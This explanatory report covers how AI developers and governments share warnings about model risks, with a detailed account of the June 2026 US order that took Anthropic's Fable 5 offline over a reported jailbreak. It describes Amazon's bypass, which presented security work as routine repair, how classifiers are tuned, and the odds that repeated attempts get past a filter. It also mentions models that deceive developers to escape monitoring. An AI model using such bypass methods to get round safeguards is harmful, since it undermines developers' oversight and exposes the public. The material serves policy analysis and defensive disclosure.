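# How governments and AI developers share information about model risks, including warnings given only by word of mouth

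## How governments and AI developers tell each other about risks

Companies that train advanced AI models and the governments that oversee them share information about the harm those models could do. Statutes require some of this sharing, but most of it, at least in the United States, is voluntary, and either side can stop. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have written fairly exact rules about what a developer must tell the state, but far less about what the state must tell a developer.

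A developer is the company that trains and releases a model, and a frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Because that level keeps changing, lawmakers have used the amount of computing in a model's training as a threshold. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning, according to the copy of the statute in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

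Developers fit these models with safeguards, which are measures to stop a model from giving dangerous help, such as training it to refuse or filtering its answers. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past these safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of behaviours, and the difference matters a good deal in judging how alarming a jailbreak is. Red-teaming means attacking a model on purpose to find jailbreaks and other faults before a hostile user does.

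Uplift is what a model adds to a person's ability to do harm, beyond the tools that person already has. A chatbot that recites a page from a public chemistry textbook provides no uplift, even if the user needs a jailbreak to get it. SB 53 doesn't use the word "uplift", but its definition of catastrophic risk applies the same idea by excluding information that anyone could find, in much the same form, from a source other than an AI model.

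Developers and governments have different information about a model's risks. The developer has the model itself, including versions without safeguards that the public can't use, and logs of what users ask and what the model answers. It can rerun a suspicious prompt a thousand times in an afternoon. It usually doesn't know who a user really is or what else that person is doing, but an intelligence service may. Governments also have secret technical knowledge, for instance about nuclear weapons, which they can use to judge whether a model's answer is correct and therefore dangerous. So a government can conclude that a model is dangerous before its developer does. It can also be wrong, because its officials may have seen one striking demonstration and have no logs to compare it with.

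### What developers must report

Incident reports are the firmest channel, and three laws require them. California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026, the start date given by the news outlet CalMatters (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) on March 27, 2026, and it will take effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The EU's requirement is in Article 55 of the AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2025 to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to do damage across the EU market.

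| Law | Who reports | To whom | How soon | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| RAISE Act, New York | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, on the same condition as in California | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
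| AI Act, Article 55, EU | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The AI Office of the European Commission and, as appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days for signatories of a voluntary code | In force |

The European reporting deadlines come from a Code of Practice, published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the law. *Article 55*, the legal text reproduced on the same site, doesn't give a number of days. Under the code, a signatory has two days to report if its model played a part in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (such as theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model), ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Each period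 starts when the developer becomes aware of the model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model was a cause is enough.

The Code also requires the most detailed reports. California's form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement of the incident, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. A first report under the Code must cover the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model and the material that documents its role, what the developer has done in response, and what it recommends the authorities do. The developer must note anything it does not yet know. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and, within 60 days of the incident's resolution, a final report with a root-cause analysis that includes the inputs and any safeguard that failed. The Commission issued a template for these reports on November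 4, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. None of these texts contains an equivalent form for governments to warn developers.

They also leave out much of what governments worry about. California and New York define a "critical safety incident" in the same four ways; New York's definition is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Three of the four require that harm has already happened: a death or injury after someone gains access to the model's weights, a death or injury after the developer loses control of the model, or harm from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if it involves more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to escape monitoring,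 in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A jailbreak that an outsider has found but nobody has yet exploited fits none of these definitions. Under the EU Code, it would count at most as a "near miss", which a developer mentions when it seems connected to a real incident.

Both states require some disclosure before any harm occurs. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model.

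These duties may apply to only a few companies. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only two publicly known frontier developers as of January 26, 2026, xAI and OpenAI. Anthropic was not on the list. The count is almost a year old, and the number may well have grown.

New York's 72-hour period starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. If an official tells a developer that its model has caused an incident but declines to say how, the period might never start, because a bare assertion is arguably not such a fact. California's term, "discovering", is even vaguer.

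States may share the reports that developers file with them. California's attorney general or Office of Emergency Services may send reports to the federal government after considering trade secrets and national security, and the New York office may send them to other government bodies. Both states exempt the reports from public-records requests. The public will get anonymised summaries, and California's first is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

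### Executive Order 14409 and early access

In the United States, the federal government and AI developers share information about risks under voluntary arrangements. The main one is Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on June 2, 2026, and which includes provisions that bear on the exchange of warnings. The Federal Register published the full text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

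The order directs the Treasury Secretary, working with the National Security Agency (NSA), the civilian cyber agency CISA and the National Cyber Director, to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days. Participation is voluntary for companies. The clearinghouse is to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them, and prioritize and distribute patches. As worded, the order covers weaknesses in software generally, of the sort that AI models have become good at finding. It does not mention weaknesses in a model's own safeguards.

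The order also calls for a framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model", a label that the NSA's director assigns using a classified benchmark. Asking in effect notifies the government that a release is coming. The developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", the outside organisations that get it early. The order sets no period before release to the public. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*, reported within days that OpenAI would take part. The White House finished the framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In the EU, by contrast, notice is compulsory, and the European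 Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists "Notify the Commission" first among the extra duties for systemic-risk models.

Order 14409 includes a disclaimer that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But the general provisions at the end of the order leave intact every power that agencies already hold under other laws, including export controls, so officials who want to stop a release or take a model off the market could still look to those laws.

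### CAISSI and the September accord

A small division of the Commerce Department is responsible for testing models for the federal government. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the autumn of 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that Trump had ordered a change in terminology on September 29, from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence". By October, news reports were calling the division the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

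The US centre for AI safety has a budget of $10 million, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A new director lost the job within days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute is filling in. The centre has also stopped publishing its findings on how safely models perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

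It is not entirely clear whom the staff now answer to. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House, and that a White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. All of these sources are anonymous. Critics quoted in the ABC News story fear that the White House could soften or bury findings; others think the move could bring the centre more attention and money. More immediately, a developer may not be able to tell whether a message from CAISSI is a laboratory result or the view of the president's staff.

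The intelligence agencies have also become more involved in AI policy. In October, Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that the Director of National Intelligence would head a new group on the subject that includes the vice president and the Treasury Secretary.

On the day the vocabulary changed, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Under the accord, each company is to have controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team and then an outside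 auditor are to check those controls, and a board committee is to receive the results and see that problems get fixed.

The reports go no further than the board. In both accounts, the accord does not require companies to send anything to the government, or the government to send anything to them. Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirement, and Duball found no enforcement mechanism behind the president's phrase "morally binding". The accord may be indirectly useful in a dispute over risk, because a company that keeps audited records of its own controls can check an official's claim against them.

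### What comes back from government

Test results are the part of the government's communication to developers that has some written basis. Order 14409 directs agencies to share their assessments of models' cyber capabilities with developers "as appropriate", which leaves the choice with the agencies. Under another clause, the order creates no right enforceable against the United States. A developer that suspects the government holds a bad result about its model can ask to see it but cannot use the order to compel disclosure.

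Security agencies also write threat reports, which describe what hostile groups are doing. These reports are useful to a developer when they include technical traces, such as account names or network addresses, that its staff can look up in the logs. Without such traces, a report may be accurate but give the company nothing to search for.

Officials can also telephone developers. They need no statute to call a chief executive, and a call is quick and can convey things nobody wants to put in writing. The practice already had a name when the White House issued its executive order on AI. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026), a summary for the legal site Lawfare, pointed readers to an analysis by Kevin Frazier and Alan Z. Rozenshtein titled "AI Governance by Phone Call". In the same month as the executive order, US officials pressed Anthropic by telephone to withdraw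 two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and then issued a written order that did not explain the technical concern.

It can be hard to tell a warning from a request or an order over the telephone. A warning states a risk, a request asks for a step but has no legal force, and an order requires the step under a named legal power. Telling them apart is harder still when the warning is unexplained, meaning that it names a risk but withholds the facts the developer would need to check or fix it. What should a warning say, at minimum, to be usable? When should a developer act on one, given that waiting for proof may be dangerous and withdrawing a sound model is costly? If the choice turns out badly, who is answerable, the official who gave the warning or the company that had to decide without the details?

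## The June 2026 warning to Anthropic about Fable 5

Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. It had withdrawn both by about 10 p.m. that Friday, after a day of telephone calls with senior US officials and one letter from the Commerce Department. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

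Hardly anyone on the calls has described them under their own name. Most public detail comes from unnamed officials and unnamed people close to Anthropic, who spoke to reporters while the two sides were still bargaining. The letter and the time of the shutdown are better documented, because reporters saw a copy of the letter and at least one user logged when access stopped.

### The earlier dispute over Mythos

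Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company would not let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has insisted that this dispute played no part in the events of June. Another dispute, over who could use Mythos, is more directly relevant to them.

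Anthropic announced Mythos in April and offered it to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. The programme began with 12 partners and added some 40 US software companies in consultation with security agencies. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), a reconstruction for Fortune that draws partly on The Washington Post, Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 further organisations, many of them overseas, which the administration approved, and then told officials about roughly 50 more. Those 50 already had access when officials heard of them, according to Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos*, which summarises the Post's story. Anthropic also took several days to name them, and the administration began to review export controls,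 according to another summary, Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*.

One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. WIRED's *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy* (2026) identified it as SK Telecom, which invested $100 million in Anthropic in 2023. SK denies any link with China. The White House asked Anthropic to cut the company off, and Anthropic did so at once. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that the White House says it threatened export controls at that point, while a source close to Anthropic says there was no threat. WIRED's sources support Anthropic's account. Either way, the White House had named one company and asked for one step, so Anthropic could comply without working out whether the suspicion was sound.

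The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, some officials had settled on the controls before anyone had found the jailbreak. Gizmodo advises some caution about the Post's anonymously sourced story because the paper's owner, Jeff Bezos, is also executive chairman of Amazon, whose part in the affair had become embarrassing by then.

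### Notice of the release

In the weeks before June 9, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company says it warned at launch that narrow jailbreaks were unavoidable and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually.

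Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had also told the government several times that the release was coming, and that the government did not object. Within days, Anthropic was making the stronger claim that it had "explicit approval", Axios reported on June 15, and a person close to the company told Reuters the same. None of these reports cites a document to support either claim.

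Officials, for their part, complained to Axios that Anthropic had failed to "honor" Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed a week before the release. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites multiple sources who say the government had made clear that Fable 5 would be the order's first test case. But the order set up a voluntary scheme, and the White House did not finish the framework for it until August. It is hard to see which step Anthropic could have skipped in June, though officials may have expected deference that the order did not require.

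### Amazon's finding and Jassy's call

In the days after Fable 5's release, researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested the model and found a way to get security help that its safeguards were supposed to block. Amazon promptly notified Anthropic, according to Herrera and Nolan. If so, Anthropic heard about the flaw from Amazon before any official called.

On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and added that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including those from other companies. Herrera and Nolan got this account from two people familiar with Amazon.

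Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) gives another account, from a person familiar with Amazon's discussions, who said the company was responding to the administration's request for feedback. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes two more. The Financial Times described a general conversation about frontier models on Friday. A White House official told WIRED that Jassy had called Bessent on Friday about Fable 5 specifically, and another source said Jassy had first called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who didn't answer. Amazon says only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks.

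It matters whether officials commissioned the test. thezvi guesses that the White House asked whether anyone could get attack information out of Fable 5, and that Amazon showed that this was technically possible. That would not establish how useful the information was to an attacker, a distinction that Jassy and Bessent, neither of them a security engineer, may have lost over the telephone. This is conjecture, and Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon*, found it unclear whether Amazon had tested the model at the government's request or on its own initiative.

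At least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios. GeekWire's account of the same reporting counted Amazon among the five. None of these reports names the other companies. Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and the five had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. On June 12, Anthropic believed that the government had received one narrow potential jailbreak.

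### Friday, June 12

| Time (Eastern) | Event | Form | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and others discuss the model | Meeting, with Bessent joining remotely | Officials, in Politico |
| About noon | Officials first ask for Amodei | Call | Person close to Anthropic, in Politico |
| 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat" | Call | Anthropic source, in Axios |
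| By about 1:15 pm | Amodei is speaking to senior officials | Call | Person close to Anthropic, in Politico |
| Before the order | Amodei takes part in three calls with about half a dozen senior officials | Calls | Officials, in Politico |
| 5:21 pm | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrives | Letter | Anthropic |
| Evening | Amodei tells Lutnick, "This means we can't have the model out"; Lutnick answers, "That's the point" | Call | The Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi |
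| About 10 pm | Users lose access to Fable 5 | | Axios |

The last entry has independent support. The software developer Simon Willison used a script to send repeated requests to Fable 5 and logged the cut-off at 9:59 pm (Willison, 2026).

Officials say that when they first tried to reach Amodei, Anthropic told them he was at a wellness retreat. A company spokesperson called this "absolutely false". People close to Anthropic say that it offered other senior leaders while Amodei was unavailable, and that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. That account and Amodei's own delay of up to 75 minutes can both be true if a colleague took the first call. Officials have repeatedly cited the delay as evidence of the company's attitude, though it seems minor compared with the rest of the dispute.

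Bessent, Cairncross and Lutnick were among those on the three calls, and Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, joined some of them. Amodei thought there had been a misunderstanding. He argued that the bypass was specific and less risky than a jailbreak that would get around all the model's safeguards. Bessent and Cairncross were not persuaded. A White House official told Politico that the administration had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt it had "proof". Politico did not report what the NSA concluded, or whether anyone gave its reasoning to Amodei.

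### When the 90 minutes began

The claim of a 90-minute deadline comes from Anthropic's side, and no official confirms it in these reports, which also differ on its timing. Axios's Anthropic source places the deadline in the 1 pm call, so it would have expired at 2:30 pm. Fox Business's source also places it in the initial call. Herrera and Nolan attribute the deadline to the Commerce Department and write that it set off the "flurry of frantic calls" that followed. According to the website of the training company Enterprise DNA (2026), Anthropic had 90 minutes from receipt of the letter.

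The last version doesn't fit the record. A ninety-minute period starting from the letter would have ended at 6:51 pm, but Willison could still use Fable 5 three hours later. Anthropic also says the order took effect immediately, with no grace period. The same page gives the date of Amazon's Thursday call as June 12, which was a Friday.

Officials describe a longer effort. One told Axios that they had talked to Anthropic "for hours early Friday", and others told Politico of a frantic 24 hours. In the company's account, the deadline was the opening demand, but it came at the end of a conversation if talks did begin early in the day. Politico also reports that officials tried to reach Amodei only after their morning meeting, which fits better with a start around midday. In that case, the 24 hours would mostly cover discussion within the government, since only about five and a half hours passed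 between the first request for Amodei and the letter.

The evidence best supports 1 pm as the start of the 90 minutes. If so, the letter arrived nearly three hours after the deadline, so officials did not enforce it strictly, and they may well have spent part of that time trying to change Amodei's mind.

### What was in writing

Press accounts often treat Amazon's report, the government's evidence and Lutnick's order as one thing. Only Amazon's report contained written technical findings. Amazon's researchers wrote it, and Anthropic had a copy. Anthropic passed it to the security expert Katie Moussouris, who, in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, calls it a third-party research paper. The Atlantic, in a passage that Willison quotes, calls the document she received "the White House's report", which makes it sound as if the government had put its concern in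 writing and handed it over.

Anthropic said in its Friday night statement that the government had so far given it "only" verbal evidence of a potential narrow jailbreak. The next lines of the statement changed within hours. Willison copied an early version in which Anthropic wrote that it had "reviewed the report". The version now on the company's site refers to "a report that we believe is the basis of the government's directive". The change shows that Anthropic had a document and a spoken warning, and was inferring that the document explained the warning.

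The order was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for a stated activity. Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national. This included "deemed exports", which are releases of controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

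Bloomberg and Reuters both saw copies of the letter, but seem at first to disagree about whether Lutnick gave a reason for the restrictions. Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for them, in a story republished as News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Reuters reported that he warned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, in a story republished as Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A shorter version in iTnews, under the same title, includes the phrase "unacceptable risk". Lutnick cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties".

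Both can be right. Lutnick stated a legal ground for requiring a licence, diversion to foreign military intelligence, though lawyers dispute whether it covers a model that users reach over the internet. He did not explain what had made diversion likely, or which of Fable 5's safeguards had failed. GeekWire wrote that the directive cited the jailbreak, but neither Bloomberg nor Reuters reported that it mentioned one. Anthropic says that the letter contained no specific details of the concern, which its engineers would have needed to fix anything.

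Officials then gave reporters other reasons. In *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), one told Axios that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had hardened its national security systems. Anthropic could not have met that condition by fixing the model. But Sacks wrote on X that the administration would lift the controls once Anthropic fixed the safety issue. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) gave a third reason, citing a source who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this on the calls. According to thezvi, The Verge later traced the suspicion to the earlier telecom affair.

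In July Kessler gave a further account, this time on the record, telling a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, as the place for such assessments. He did not describe any assessment CAISI had made before June 12. Members of Congress had already asked the department for the order's factual basis in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Liccardo's office, 2026).

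### Whether Anthropic refused

Sacks gave the plainest on-the-record account from the government's side. He said that a partner trusted by both sides had found a jailbreak, that the administration asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused, saying it was not a serious risk. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company's opening position was "no, we're not going to do anything, this is not a real issue". According to a senior White House official, Bessent told Amodei on one call that he was making a "bad decision". The same official described the export controls as "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

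Officials say they were baffled as well as annoyed, because they had heard Amodei compare the dangers of this technology to a nuclear bomb, yet he declined to take a product down over a known vulnerability. Three people familiar with the government's thinking told Politico that Amazon was not the only company to raise concerns, and one of them said the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Officials at the Commerce Department, the Treasury and the White House similarly told Fox Business they felt that deeper engagement would have been enough.

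People close to Anthropic reject nearly all of this. They say the first call contained a demand but no details, that senior staff took part from the beginning, and that the company never refused to fix anything. One told Politico that there was only a deadline and "never any begging — or asking — for them to work with us."

The two sides' accounts can be partly reconciled. Both agree that Amodei did not promise to withdraw the model. Politico, relying heavily on officials, also reported that he asked for more time and information, which supports Anthropic's claim that it lacked information. But Anthropic's own source told Axios that company officials argued on the calls that Amazon's jailbreak was simple and that other models could do the same. They could hardly have argued this without knowing which jailbreak was at issue. The claim of "no details" is therefore credible for the first call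 but less so for the whole afternoon. By the end, Anthropic seems to have known roughly what Amazon had found, but not why the government considered it so serious.

Sacks alleges that Amodei refused a repair, but the two sides' accounts conflict and neither has been confirmed. The offer may have meant little in practice. Training a new filter took Anthropic part of the following two and a half weeks, so in 90 minutes it could only withdraw the model or keep it running. thezvi considers the jailbreak claim nonsense but still thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down and argued afterwards.

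### What testing found

Moussouris runs Luta Security, a firm that helps organisations handle reports of software flaws. She sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave her the Amazon report and asked for her opinion, as Fortune (2026) also reported. She told The Atlantic that the company is not paying her. She is an expert, but the public heard her view because Anthropic chose her to read a report that few others had seen.

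According to Moussouris, the researchers worked with open-source code that had publicly known flaws and with new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems but cooperated when they presented the work as ordinary repair. They then needed several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris does not consider this a bypass. She argues that defenders find, fix and test flaws every day, and that nobody could remove this ability without making the model worse at defence.

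Andrew Morris, founder of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, was only slightly more concerned. He told The Wall Street Journal that the report showed Fable 5 finding bugs in at least four programs. GeekWire quotes him as saying this was "still a long way from dangerous cybersecurity information". More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, though Moussouris says the colleagues who joined her had not read the paper.

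Anthropic then tested other models on the same material. Many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. In one case in the Amazon report, Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. All eight other models that Anthropic lists could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic had mentioned only the identification of "previously known, minor vulnerabilities", not any exploit code. This omission made the first public description milder than the later one, though it does not change the comparison with weaker models.

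These results are evidence about uplift, because an attacker gains nothing by coaxing help out of Fable 5 if a weaker model that anyone can use gives the same help. They are weaker evidence about what the technique can do. Someone who worried that the safeguards had failed could argue that Amazon happened to try easy targets, and that the same technique might draw out more on hard ones. To settle this, thezvi proposes an experiment on real, unpatched software with a flaw that Mythos can find and exploit but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 can't. It would test whether someone using Amazon's technique on Fable 5 does better than someone using the weaker models. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but it has described no test of this kind.

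Anthropic says a bypass can be real and still harmless because of how its filters are designed. Small AI systems called classifiers check each exchange and block requests that look dangerous. As a safety margin, Anthropic sets them to also block some requests that are probably innocent, and it made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A jailbreak may get requests in the margin past the filters without bringing the user close to the model's dangerous abilities. Anthropic considers Amazon's finding a bypass of this kind, which is a milder reading than the government's but concedes more than Moussouris does.

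Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only the method in the Amazon report, so it doesn't measure Fable 5's resistance to other jailbreaks. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during everyday coding. Moussouris had predicted that any repair would weaken the model for defenders, and the title of a post she published in July, as listed on her firm's site, is a complaint that the restored Fable 5 is still slowing them down. When the classifier blocks a request, the system passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic had found could do the same work. For this technique, the repair may therefore have had more effect on which model answers than on what a user can obtain.

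In a post celebrating the return of its product, Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose supposed failure had led to the order. That need not contradict the NSA's reading of Amazon's findings, because strong safeguards can still have a gap.

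### How access came back

Talks began at once, and Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown spent hours over the weekend on calls with Lutnick and Cairncross, according to Politico's follow-up, *Anthropic Meets Trump Officials to Resolve AI Export Restrictions* (2026). By Sunday senior technical staff had arrived in Washington, and on Monday, June 15, they met officials at the Commerce Department. Herrera and Nolan reported that by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. They also cite press accounts that officials insisted on safeguards nobody could bypass, which Anthropic and many outside experts consider impossible with current methods.

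Lutnick first relaxed the order two weeks later, in another letter. On June 26 he wrote that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the terms, under which Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply the model to the entities on an attached list, their foreign employees or its own foreign employees. Fable 5, the model that Amazon had tested, stayed offline.

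The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Access to Mythos 5 remained limited to a set of US organisations while Anthropic and the government discussed the other Glasswing partners. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome "a fragile truce". Officials had reportedly demanded perfect safeguards, but they accepted a classifier that left a small fraction of attempts unblocked, and Anthropic still expected people to find new jailbreaks.

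Anthropic announced several commitments alongside the release, which it described as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. It did not say whether the government had made any of them a condition. Anthropic will give designated agencies earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with its staff on hand during testing. It will quickly notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share the safeguards it builds in response so that the government can test them, and send officials its threat reports before publication. It will also take part in the clearinghouse for software flaws that Order 14409 created, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. The announcement lists no promise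 from the government to put its next warning in writing or to show the developer the evidence behind it.

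## What evidence a warning should carry

A technical warning about an AI model is usable if the developer can check the claim, judge how serious it is and fix the cause. In June 2026, Anthropic received a report from Amazon containing material that engineers could rerun and that Anthropic could use to train a new classifier. The first call from officials that month contained, by the company's account, a demand and a deadline, which Anthropic could only comply with or dispute.

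A complete warning has seven parts: the exact model version and its settings, the inputs and full outputs, the success rate over repeated tries, the alleged harm, a comparison with other available models and tools, the name of whoever found the flaw, and a list of who else knows about it. A developer that has the inputs can measure the success rate itself and try the same inputs on rival models, but it can't learn from its own servers what harm an official has in mind or how many outsiders already have the technique. An official with only ten minutes should therefore explain the harm, say who else has the technique, and pass on the inputs.

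### Reproducing the flaw

A warning should name the exact model version, because developers often release one underlying model in several forms. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so a complaint about "Anthropic's new model" could concern either. The warning should also describe the settings, which matter as much as the version. When Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's systems in 2025, OpenAI switched off the mechanism that bans suspicious accounts and let the testers read the private reasoning of its monitoring models, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Engineers can learn which layer of protection is weak from a flaw found under those conditions, but not whether an outsider would find the flaw before being banned.

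When Fable 5's classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic notifies the user when this happens, but a tester who copies the answer without the notice could mistakenly attribute it to Fable 5. A developer that doesn't know which version or settings the tester used may test the wrong system, fail to reproduce the problem and dismiss a real flaw.

Engineers need the exact text, the order of the messages and any attached files. A description can't replace these inputs, because a classifier may block one wording and pass another that means the same. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, tried the reporting buttons inside Google's product and found that a user can mark an answer as unsafe but can't describe the method that produced it. A developer that sees only the answer can block it, but the method still works for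 other questions.

A warning should include the model's failed outputs as well as its successful ones. A jailbreak that produces fifty supposed software flaws, only two of them real, is of little use to someone who can't tell which two. If the tester forwards only the best answer, the developer will overestimate the danger.

Models answer with some randomness, so one demonstration is weak evidence in either direction. If a technique works with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p = 0.05, an engineer who tries ten times has a 60% chance of never succeeding and may report that the flaw doesn't exist. An attacker who uses a script to try a hundred times has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer also needs the original success rate to know whether its repair has worked.

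The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. If 1% of attempts got an answer, 300 attempts would give an attacker a 95% chance of getting at least one. Anthropic says the few answers that still get through lack the detail an attacker would need. Hundreds of blocked attempts are also easy to notice. OpenAI says that by the end of the British tests, anyone developing a universal attack would have set off so many moderation flags that monitoring would probably have caught them.

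### Judging the danger

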